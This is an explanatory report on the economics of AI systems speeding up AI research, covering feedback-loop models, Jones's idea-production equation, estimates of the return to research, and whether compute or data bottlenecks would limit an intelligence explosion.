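# The economics of AI that speeds up AI research: effects on investment and technological progress

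## What does it mean for AI to speed up AI research?

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do tasks in AI research and engineering that people used to do. These tasks range from suggesting a hypothesis to carrying out a whole project. Most of what companies hand over today falls between the two, such as writing code, starting experiments, and finding out why an experiment crashed. This work produces better AI systems, which can then do more of the next round of work, so economists study the process as a feedback loop.

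### How a new model comes about

A model such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude is a very large set of numbers. A long computation called a training run adjusts these numbers until the model predicts text well and carries out tasks. The run requires data and chip time. Researchers choose the network's design, the data, and the rules for adjusting the numbers, and AI research is largely a search for better choices.

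*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides the research behind a new model into four activities. Researchers think of ideas and rank them. They design experiments, writing and debugging code and collecting datasets. They then run the experiments, sometimes across many machines that someone has to monitor for failures, and analyse the results, which suggest further ideas. Successful ideas go into the core training run for the next model. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) adds other steps in developing a model, such as building evaluations and catching bugs during training, and notes that a failure at any one of them can hold up everything else.

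AI agents, models that run code and work through many steps with little supervision, now take part in all of these activities, though to very different degrees. OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of work and found that every category grew between January and August 2026, but high-level planning was still a very small fraction of the total. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, similarly reports that the company's Claude models match or beat skilled people at executing a well-specified experiment but fall well short of them in choosing goals.

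### The inputs and how to measure their effect

Economic models reduce this process to a few inputs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses the five below. Cunningham works at METR, which measures what AI systems can do.

| Input | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | People who do or directly support AI research | A company that goes from 1,000 researchers to 1,200 has 20% more of this input |
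| Experimental compute | Computation for trial runs and tests that produce knowledge and not a released model | About 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 |
| Research inference compute | Computation for running AI systems that do research work | More than $600 a day, at customer prices, for the median OpenAI researcher in mid-August 2026 |
| Training compute | Computation for training a model that goes into use | About 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 |
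| Data | Text, images and practice tasks from which a model learns | A developer with 100,000 graded programming exercises that buys 20,000 more has 20% more of this kind of data |

The split of OpenAI's compute, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, is an outside estimate by Josh You of the research group Epoch AI. The three kinds of compute often use the same chips, which companies can reassign quickly. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and the number of chips allocated to one kind of training on Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week. About 85% of the freed capacity went to other models.

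Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so it doubles when a model can reach that level with half the compute. As a simple gauge, Cunningham and colleagues use the compute needed to train a model that predicts text as well as GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. Better methods cut that compute by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, which means efficiency doubled nine and a half times, or roughly once every nine months. GPT-2 is weak by current standards, and a fuller measure would also count abilities it never had.

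An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed. If 1% more experimental compute brings 0.4% more improvements, the elasticity is 0.4. If the elasticity stays constant, it acts as an exponent, so doubling the compute multiplies the flow of improvements by 2 to the power 0.4, or about 1.32. An elasticity below one therefore means each extra unit of the input adds less than the unit before.

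### A scale for capability

Capability is harder to measure than compute. A test stops distinguishing between the best models once they get nearly everything right, and there may be no test that is informative for both a 2022 model and a 2026 model. Epoch AI designed the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to address this problem by combining scores from 41 benchmarks. A statistical fit gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, which describes how sharply scores rise with capability. Models that have taken several of the benchmarks link the easy ones to the hard ones. A model needs results on only four benchmarks to receive a score.

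The index's scale is arbitrary, set by Epoch AI so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, scores 130 and GPT-5, from 2025, scores 150. It has no maximum, and only differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch AI intends a step from 100 to 110 to be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. When the index came out, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models that reason at length before they answer, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason in this way.

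In the regression that Cunningham and colleagues use, a doubling of training compute is associated with a gain of about 4.5 points on the ECI. This conversion is useful, but it has the same weaknesses as the index. Developers can tune their models to popular benchmarks, and a specialised model may score low despite being excellent in its own field. A linear trend in the ECI also does not imply a linear trend in economic outcomes such as revenue or a research team's output.

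### The chain from research to income and back

Suppose researchers find a method that halves the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. A company could use it to train an equally capable model with half the compute, but more likely it will keep its compute budget and train a stronger model. If doubling algorithmic efficiency is worth as much as doubling training compute, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, that model would be about 4.5 ECI points stronger.

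The stronger model contributes to the next round of research in two ways. As a research agent, it helps to find the next method, which Cunningham and colleagues call the core feedback loop. It also earns money, which buys chips, data and staff. In the full chain, research produces methods, methods produce capability, capability produces income, and income pays for more research. The elasticities along any loop multiply, so one low elasticity can offset several high ones. If 1% more algorithmic efficiency gave 2% more capability, and 1% more capability gave 0.3% more improvements, each 1% gain in efficiency would lead to 0.6% more improvements through the core loop.

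Income here can mean the output of a whole economy or the revenue of one AI company. If it means company revenue, Cunningham and colleagues consider the loop "self-evidently already occurring", since a company that sells more can buy more chips. They add that investors have largely financed the laboratories' budgets so far, based on their expectations more than on current revenue. They expect the loops through the wider economy to run more slowly than the core loop.

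Gains in capability may also fail to raise income, because the core loop needs only the abilities that improve algorithms, while income depends on abilities that customers will pay for. Cunningham and colleagues call the first kind narrow and the second broad, and they think it plausible that narrow capabilities could accelerate while broad ones lag.

### Good's argument and its missing step

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good described how such a loop might run away. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine "could design even better machines", and there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion".

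The first inference is safe almost by definition, since a machine better than people at everything is also better at designing machines. The second does not follow, because a first improvement doesn't guarantee anything about the size of later ones. For the series to take off, each gain in ability has to bring a proportionate gain in the ability to make the next improvement. Good says "unquestionably" but gives no argument for this. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) names this assumption the proportionality thesis and calls it the most crucial one in the argument.

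Chalmers also shows how the thesis might fail. A 10% increase in intelligence might yield only a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, in which case the total gain would never exceed about 21%. With a steady 10% gain per generation, the twenty-fifth generation would be more than ten times as capable as the starting point. The thesis could also fail because intelligence has a ceiling, or because more intelligent systems are not always better designers. Chalmers did not find these objections decisive, and thought it more likely that people would prevent an explosion or not want to cause one.

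Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, is much more skeptical of the growth assumption. Thorstad argues that in most fields, good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. In the United States, each billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. In semiconductors, research productivity fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014.

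However, chips kept improving on schedule throughout those years because the semiconductor industry kept putting more people and money into research. Rising difficulty does not stop progress if effort rises fast enough, and where AI does the research, better AI adds to that effort. Good's missing step therefore depends on how fast effort grows relative to difficulty, and economists have since written down an explicit condition for this.

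### Four ideas that often get mixed up

Discussions of Good's argument tend to slide between four different claims.

*AI assists researchers.* People direct the work and AI makes them faster. A tool that permanently doubled every researcher's output would raise the pace of progress once, and the pace would keep rising only if AI's help kept growing.

*AI could do all AI research.* Cunningham and colleagues define this as the point at which AI can autonomously make improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers, at equal cost. The definition concerns ability, so companies might still employ human researchers because adoption is slow or regulators require it.

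*Self-sustaining acceleration* means that progress keeps getting faster with no growth in outside inputs such as researchers or chips. For example, a laboratory with a fixed number of researchers and chips might double its algorithmic efficiency in the first year, triple it in the second and quadruple it in the third.

An *intelligence explosion*, in the strict sense that Cunningham and colleagues use, means that capability becomes infinite in finite time. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, showed how this could happen arithmetically in a 1996 passage that Chalmers quotes. AI researchers double their own computing speed after two years, and the faster researchers need only one year for the next doubling, then six months, then three, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Infinite growth is physically impossible, so this can't be a literal forecast. Chalmers uses the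 term more loosely, for any rapid rise far beyond human ability by Good's mechanism.

These need not occur together or in a fixed order. AI could do all the research while progress slowed down, if new methods became harder to find faster than the AI improved at finding them. Acceleration could also begin while people still do some of the research, because it depends on how much each gain contributes to the next. The acceleration may well be temporary. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level programs that do a model's arithmetic on the chip. If kernels already run at 50% of the possible efficiency, AI can at most double it. The result would be a growth spurt, which might still be large enough to matter a great deal to investors.

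People have used "recursive self-improvement" to describe nearly all of this. The origin of the phrase is unclear, but Cunningham and colleagues credit Yudkowsky's writings of 2001 and 2008, which extended Good's argument, with popularizing it. In its loosest sense, it covers any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which includes almost every technology. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper from the research institute RAND, apply it to AI systems that contribute to their own improvement. Anthropic uses it only for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously.

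Because the term "recursive self-improvement" is used so loosely, companies can seem to contradict each other when they don't. *RSI Is the New AGI*, a 2026 article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that OpenAI has written of "early signs" of it in today's systems. Anthropic, using a stricter definition, wrote that "we are not there yet". Both statements are consistent with Sarma and colleagues' finding that AI already automates significant parts of AI research, but no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its successors.

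### What the companies have announced

OpenAI has the most specific goals. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in a livestream that the company aimed to build an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, according to *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. Harvey (2025) writes in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* that the second system would handle entire research projects on its own.

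On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached the first goal. OpenAI defines an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The human direction is still considerable. In the six months before the announcement, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. Fortune (2026) reported that the researcher planned for 2028 would also set its own research questions. OpenAI still describes that researcher as working under human supervision, and says it does not yet know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement.

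The other leading companies have mostly offered forecasts rather than targets. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in 2025 that an automated AI researcher was "a few years away", according to Chan and colleagues. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark estimated a more than 60% chance that an AI model will fully train its own successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). A month later, Anthropic gave no date in its own publication and called the outcome "not inevitable".

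## When does AI that improves AI keep accelerating?

Most economists who study AI research automation use an equation from Charles Jones's *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995) to weigh the growth of research effort against the growing difficulty of finding ideas. The equation can explain why American growth stayed roughly constant during the twentieth century while the number of researchers rose exponentially.

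### Effort against difficulty

Let A be the existing stock of ideas and R the research effort. For AI, A is algorithmic efficiency, and R covers the researchers' work and the compute they use for it. Jones's equation is

growth rate of A = θ × R^λ × A^(−β)

where θ is a constant that sets the scale.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much a bigger research effort speeds up progress at a given moment. At λ = 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate. In practice, λ is usually below 1 because researchers duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results, which economists call "stepping on toes". At λ = 0.5, doubling the effort raises the growth rate by only 41%.

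The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. At β = 1, doubling A halves the growth rate that the same effort yields. At β = 0, ideas get no harder to find, so a constant number of researchers can keep A growing at a constant rate. If β were negative, each discovery would make the next one easier, and growth would accelerate even without AI.

A grows steadily only if R^λ rises as fast as A^β, so A grows λ/β times as fast as R. This ratio is the return to research, the number of times A doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. At a return of 0.5, efficiency doubles once for every two doublings of effort.

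Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb applied this equation to the American economy and to several industries in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), and concluded that ideas do get harder to find. For the economy as a whole, they measured A as total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital don't explain. A grew by 1.41% a year between 1948 and 2014, while research effort grew by 5.15% a year. Assuming λ = 1, they estimated β at about 3.1 and the return at about 0.32. At that β, the country needs about 8.6 times as many researchers each time productivity doubles to keep it growing at the same pace.

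The evidence for this figure is weaker than it seems. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, refitted the same data without fixing λ and found a similar return of about 0.25, but they could not rule out λ = 0, which would mean that research effort had no effect on productivity. Effort and productivity rose together so closely that nearly seventy years of data carry about as much information on the separate exponents as three independent observations. The estimate of the return is acceptable if we already assume that research drives productivity, but the data give little support for that assumption.

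### When AI does the research

Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Each time efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to A. Putting A in the place of R gives

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ − β)

If λ is larger than β, the growth rate of A rises as A rises, so progress accelerates. If λ is smaller, progress slows down, and if the two are equal, A grows at a constant rate. Good's argument lacked this condition for acceleration, which is the same as the return to research exceeding one, as long as β is positive.

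AI is unusual in how fast R could grow. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), full automation would multiply the AI research workforce by a hundred within months or years at the current pace of efficiency gains. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

The handover itself would also cause a one-time jump in R. Chan, Winter and colleagues estimate that when AI reaches expert level at running costs similar to today's, one leading developer's chips could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers. That jump would speed up progress, but the exponent λ − β determines what happens afterwards.

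With β = 1, a return of 1.5 means that each doubling of efficiency takes 0.71 times as long as the last. If the first takes six months, the next three take 4.2, 3 and 2.1 months, and infinitely many doublings take roughly 20 months in total, about 3.4 times as long as the first. At a return of 0.7, each doubling takes 1.23 times as long as the last, so the first four take 6, 7.4, 9.1 and 11.2 months. Progress never stops but keeps slowing. Five doublings, a 32-fold gain, take about 17 months at the higher return and 47 at the lower one.

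Whether progress keeps accelerating depends only on the ratio of λ to β, but how quickly its pace changes depends on the difference between them, because each doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before it.

| Return | λ | β | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for infinitely many doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.71 | 3.4 times the first |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 4.8 times the first |
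| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.89 | 9.2 times the first |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 | 1.23 | Unlimited |
| 0.7 | 1 | 1.43 | 1.35 | Unlimited |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 1.16 | Unlimited |

Economists can often use historical data, such as the American productivity data, to estimate the ratio much more precisely than the separate exponents. They can therefore say more about whether progress would accelerate than about how quickly.

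Progress accelerates as long as each doubling of efficiency requires less than twice as much work as the last. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates this with AI systems that write research papers. One system writes one paper a month, and after two months its first two papers have doubled efficiency, so the same chips can run two systems. If the next doubling requires six papers, the two systems need three months, and progress is slowing. If it requires three papers, they need a month and a half, and progress is accelerating. Ideas have become harder to find in both cases, since the second doubling requires more papers than the first.

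### Adding up the loops

In 2026 people still do part of the research, and effort does not rise one for one with efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues therefore use a more general form of the condition, in which acceleration sustains itself if the strengths of all the loops add up to more than one. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it.

The baseline model has two loops leading from algorithmic efficiency back to new improvements. The direct loop reflects how existing discoveries affect the search for new ones, and its strength is 1 − β in Jones's notation. The core loop runs through capability and had a strength of 0.6 in the earlier example. If β = 0.7, the direct loop adds 0.3, for a total of 0.9. This is below 1, so progress slows. If better AI raised the strength of the core loop to 0.8, the total would be 1.1 and progress would accelerate.

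The same rule applies when AI does all the research. The core loop then has strength λ, so the sum 1 − β + λ exceeds one exactly when λ exceeds β, meaning that the return to research (λ/β) exceeds one. When AI does only part of the work, the return must be higher. If 1% more efficiency adds only 0.5% to total research effort, the return must exceed two. Cheaper inference, chip purchases and national income create further loops, which can keep progress accelerating when the core loop is too weak to do so alone.

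Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, uses stability theory to derive a closely related threshold. A small improvement grows from one development cycle to the next if a reproduction number, similar to the one epidemiologists use for infections, is above one. This number is the boost that a gain in capability gives to later research, divided by the rate at which research gets harder.

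This approach shows why self-sustaining acceleration is hard to recognise from outside. In Burtsev's basic model, more money, chips or staff speed up progress without changing the reproduction number, so fast progress does not prove that AI is driving it. A system with a reproduction number slightly above one may accelerate too slowly at first for anyone to notice. An industry can also be above one when no single company is, if companies learn enough from each other.

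The time it takes to build a successor also limits how fast AI progress can accelerate. A small gain can multiply by at most the reproduction number in each cycle, however much research is done. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a six-month cycle, the gain needs at least six months to grow by half. If research keeps getting harder, the reproduction number can fall below one again, which ends the acceleration until someone finds a new approach.

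### How fast do algorithms improve?

Researchers usually estimate the return to research by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Neither is easy to measure. Nobody can observe algorithmic efficiency directly, so researchers usually infer its growth by taking the rise in capability and subtracting the part that extra training compute explains.

Most of these studies concern pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues found that efficiency roughly tripled each year between 2012 and 2023, doubling about every eight months (95% confidence interval: 5 to 14 months). In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues found that efficiency rose by a factor of 2.5 a year for the largest models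 but only 1.5 for small ones.

Estimates that include later stages of training are higher. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates the gain at 3.5 times a year, and *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress* (Ho, 2026) estimates it at ten times a year.

All these figures concern the compute needed to train a model, but how many AI researchers a company can run depends on the compute needed to use one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) therefore starts from the inference compute that models need to reach a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Excluding gains from better hardware, efficiency by this measure rose 3.2-fold a year. This estimate comes from a few open models over a short period, and pooling it with three estimates from training lowers it to 2.5-fold.

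Research effort has grown about as fast as algorithmic efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that each year, staff at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold and the computing capacity of AI chips grew 3.3-fold. They assume that effort tripled each year. They also use the estimate that efficiency tripled, so their return to research is one, which is exactly the threshold. The table keeps their assumption about effort and changes only the rate of algorithmic progress.

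| Source | What it covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | Return if effort triples each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining, small models | 1.5 times | 0.4 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining, largest models | 2.5 times | 0.8 |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Pretraining | 3 times | 1.0 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | All of training | 3.5 times | 1.1 |
| Ho | All of training | 10 times | 2.1 |

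So the choice between published rates of progress can move the return from far below one to above two. Effort is also uncertain, because Cunningham and colleagues don't know how the companies divide their spending between people and different kinds of compute. They also leave out research inference compute, which was probably small before coding agents became common.

### Estimates from other kinds of software

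Dividing one growth rate by another gives a reliable estimate of the return only when both rates are steady. Erdil and colleagues show how far off the estimate can otherwise be, using Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers keep unusually detailed records. The program's efficiency grew by 55% a year between 2013 and 2024, and the number of tests its developers ran grew by 23% a year, which suggests a return of 2.4. But progress was uneven and jumped in 2020, when the developers added a neural network. Fitting Jones's equation to the whole series gave a return of only 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15.

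The same fit gives λ = 0.39 and β = 0.48. If the effort put into developing Stockfish rose in proportion to the program's efficiency, each doubling of efficiency would take only about 6% longer than the last. Progress can therefore stay fast for a long time even when the return is below one.

Erdil and colleagues had much less data for four other areas. They combined a single figure for efficiency growth with broad prior assumptions about the exponents, and measured effort by the number of people publishing on the subject. Eth and Davidson report the central estimates.

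| Area | Time for efficiency to double | Period | Return to research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 2012–2022 | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (use of training data) | 11 months | 2015–2019 | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logical constraints | 2 years | 1997–2018 | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 1998–2018 | 1.1 |

All four estimates of the return to research effort are above one, but they are very uncertain. For computer vision, the 5th to 95th percentile range is 0.8 to 2.4, and even that range assumes that counting authors is the right way to measure effort. In a young field, a narrow measure, such as the staff of the leading companies, can grow much faster than a broad one, such as everyone who publishes, and faster growth in measured effort gives a lower estimated return for the same progress.

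A more recent paper, Ho and Whitfill's *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (2025), gives central estimates of the return between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. Chan, Winter and colleagues calculate that if the return stayed at that level after full automation and no other bottleneck appeared, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

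Among the older estimates, Eth and Davidson give most weight to computer vision, and then they adjust upwards. Developers also improve models after pretraining, such as by fine-tuning them or giving them tools, and these gains multiply those from better pretraining. Eth and Davidson think this could raise the return by up to a factor of two. New abilities, which efficiency measures mostly miss, could plausibly double it again. Eth and Davidson's best guess for the return in recent years is between 1 and 4. There is good evidence that these additional gains exist, but the factors of two are judgements.

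### Hidden growth in compute and data

A serious objection to all these estimates is that compute grew quickly during the years they cover, and researchers used it to run more and larger experiments. An estimate that counts only people credits researchers with progress that the additional chips made possible.

A made-up example shows how large the bias could be. Suppose efficiency grows 90% a year and the number of researchers grows 30%, so the return appears to be 3. If experimental compute makes up half of research effort and grows 110% a year, total effort grows 70%, and the true return is only about 1.3. Holding the number of chips fixed would weaken the loop further, because only half of the effort would keep growing.

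Eth and Davidson raise this objection themselves and offer several replies. One is that more efficient algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments over time. This was already happening in the years the data cover, which weakens the reply because the estimates already include part of the benefit.

Eth and Davidson also reply that automation would change how research is done. AI researchers could design experiments more carefully, find bugs before a run starts and stop runs once the result is clear. They could also focus on methods that need little compute, such as better prompts and tools, or learn more from small experiments. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. Even so, Eth and Davidson lower their estimate of the return to between 0.5 and 2 if hardware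 is fixed, a range that includes the threshold.

Past algorithmic progress could also be a misleading guide because it may have depended on growing compute. Some algorithms show their advantage only in very large training runs, which would explain why Gundlach and colleagues found faster progress at larger scales. Researchers may have been picking the easiest ideas at each new scale, and with a fixed stock of chips they would have no new scale to move to. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only up to a limit set by training compute. Automated research could then produce excellent algorithms that had little effect until more chips arrived.

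But Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a more hopeful explanation, that researchers may have developed algorithms for large runs because they expected large runs. A company that could not get more chips would have reason to look for methods that work well on the ones it had, as university laboratories already do to some extent. Historical data can't settle this, because compute at the leading companies has kept growing.

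Growth in data creates a similar problem. If a developer filters its text better or buys better practice tasks, its model will be more capable for the same training compute, and the usual method counts the gain as algorithmic progress. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress Is Data Progress* (2025) that better data accounts for most of the measured gains. Cunningham and colleagues think that better filtering is probably a one-time improvement, while AI may be able to help produce practice tasks. The objection therefore lowers the return after automation more if the past gains came mostly from filtering than if they came mostly from practice tasks.

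### From ranges to probabilities

In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) simulate progress after AI has taken over all AI research. For each run, they randomly draw values for the uncertain quantities, including the return to research and how much software can improve before it reaches its limits. They estimate a probability of about 60% that software improvements alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about 20% that they would compress more than ten years into one.

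The limits are the most speculative part of the simulation. The two researchers estimated them by interviewing people about how far software might surpass the efficiency of the human brain, then asking others to review the answers. In an online discussion of the paper, one of the researchers agreed with critics that the uncertainty is far wider than the simulation assumes, and that a wider range would make very dramatic accelerations more likely. A wider range would also make it more likely that the limit is not far above the first fully automated researchers, in which case even a high return to research would produce only a short burst of progress.

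## Would scarce compute, data or human judgement hold automated research back?

The calculations so far treat research effort as a single quantity that doubles when the number of AI researchers doubles. But researchers also need chips to test their ideas, and a company that gets a thousand times as much thinking labour does not also get a thousand times as many chips. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between thinking labour and experimental compute.

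### The arithmetic of a bottleneck

Economists often describe such a pair of inputs with a constant-elasticity production function:

R = [γ × E^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

R is research effort, as in Jones's equation. E is experimental compute and L is the combined thinking labour of people and AI systems. Both start at one. The weight γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1, and at the start 1% more compute raises research effort by γ%. The elasticity of substitution is σ (sigma). At σ = 1 the formula simplifies to R = E^γ × L^(1−γ).

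Suppose the weights are equal (γ = 0.5), compute stays fixed, and AI raises thinking labour a thousandfold. At σ = 1, research effort rises about 32-fold, the square root of 1,000. At σ = 0.5, the formula becomes R = 1/(0.5 + 0.5/1,000), so research effort slightly less than doubles. The labour term is already close to zero, and the compute term keeps research effort below twice its starting level however much labour the company adds.

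| Elasticity of substitution | Effort with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With a million times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 8.3 | 14 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | None |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | 250,000 | None |

Any elasticity below one limits how far effort can rise, but the limit can be high. At σ = 0.8, effort can rise 16-fold, which would make progress four times as fast at first if λ = 0.5.

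Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what this means for acceleration once AI can do all the researchers' thinking. If σ is above one, λ must still exceed β. If σ equals one, (1−γ) × λ must exceed β, so with equal weights the return to research must be above two. If σ is below one, effort approaches its ceiling and the acceleration ends, unless β is negative, which they consider fairly implausible.

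### What four companies' choices suggest

Whitfill and Wu also tried to estimate σ, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When compute becomes cheaper relative to staff, a company that wants to keep its costs down will use more compute per employee, and the size of the increase shows how easily compute replaces people. If wages double relative to the price of compute, compute per employee should rise by a factor of 2^σ, which is about 6 if σ is 2.58 and 1.4 if σ is 0.5.

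The baseline estimate is 2.58 (standard error 0.34), which implies that compute and labour are strong substitutes. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over the period, and the companies bought so much more of it that the share of spending on staff fell.

The second estimate assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models. It therefore replaces research compute with the number of such experiments a company can run, which is its research compute divided by the compute of a frontier training run. These experiments became more expensive relative to wages, because frontier models grew faster than the price of compute fell. Companies nevertheless spent a growing share of their budgets on them, as one would expect if the experiments were essential. This version gives an elasticity of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative elasticity is impossible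 in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra thinking adds nothing without extra experiments.

The second version also weakens Eth and Davidson's reply that better algorithms let a fixed stock of chips run more experiments. Better algorithms make both the experiments and the frontier model more efficient. If a useful experiment has to use a fixed fraction of the frontier model's training compute, a company with the same chips still can't run more experiments.

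Whitfill and Wu do not settle on either version. The baseline uses better data, but if it were correct, adding training compute to the regression should not have changed the result. Both versions use only 27 observations. The staff counts include people outside research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and similar sources. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024.

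Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They suggest that companies randomly assign different amounts of labour and experimental compute to research teams. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### Where research compute goes

Later evidence makes the assumption of a constant one-third ratio look doubtful. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's final training runs accounted for about a tenth of its spending on training and research compute in 2024, which totalled about $5 billion. Epoch AI combines the two categories because it does not know how OpenAI distinguishes them.

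Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found a similar pattern at MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their compute spending when they went public. Final runs made up about 23% of research and development compute spending at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so their share of the computation may be lower than their share of the spending.

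Researchers have directly measured how compute was used to develop a few open models. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) tracked the development of Olmo 3, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI. Final runs used 18% of the 8.3 million chip-hours, excluding the generation of synthetic data. Experiments and failed runs took 68.5% of the compute for pretraining and more than 91% in the stages after it. One reason for the higher share in later stages is that researchers have less theory to guide them in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from the scores its attempts receive. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the developers had to run multiple experiments to find the best settings for each base model. For the speech model Moshi, *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) puts the final training at less than 4% of the project's compute.

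Development took about half of the compute for the Allen Institute's earlier models and 82% for Olmo 3. If that share changed as much at the companies Whitfill and Wu studied, their second estimate could be badly wrong, as they acknowledge.

Heavy spending on experiments is better evidence about the weight γ than about σ, so it does not by itself prove that compute is a bottleneck. But if σ is low, γ matters a great deal. At σ = 0.5, raising γ from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the ceiling on research effort from 2 to 1.25.

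### Progress that depends on scale

Training compute may be a bottleneck too. Gundlach and colleagues trained small language models with and without the main innovations of the past decade. Together, these innovations cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of only 7.9, whereas Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had estimated a factor of roughly 20,000.

Most of the difference may come from scale. The largest innovation was the Transformer, the network design behind current language models, which replaced an older design called the LSTM. Its efficiency advantage grows with the size of the training run. When Gundlach and colleagues set a more demanding performance target, the advantage rose from 7.9 times to 29 times, and by extrapolation it reached 352 times at the scale of 2023. A better balance between model size and training data, known as Chinchilla scaling, improved efficiency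 by a further factor of 3.7. These two changes account for 88% of the doublings in efficiency that Gundlach and colleagues can explain.

In the current version of their paper, the total gain between 2012 and 2023 is 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year. This is lower than the 2.5 that Cunningham and colleagues cite from the same work. If effort tripled each year, the lower figure would reduce the return to research from 0.8 to about 0.7.

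If training compute stopped growing, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM would stop growing too. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a company training the same modern design on ever more compute, with no new ideas, would appear to improve its efficiency by 63% a year relative to the LSTM but not at all relative to an ordinary Transformer. The innovations that help equally at every scale raised efficiency by only a factor of 2.6 over eleven years, or about 9% a year.

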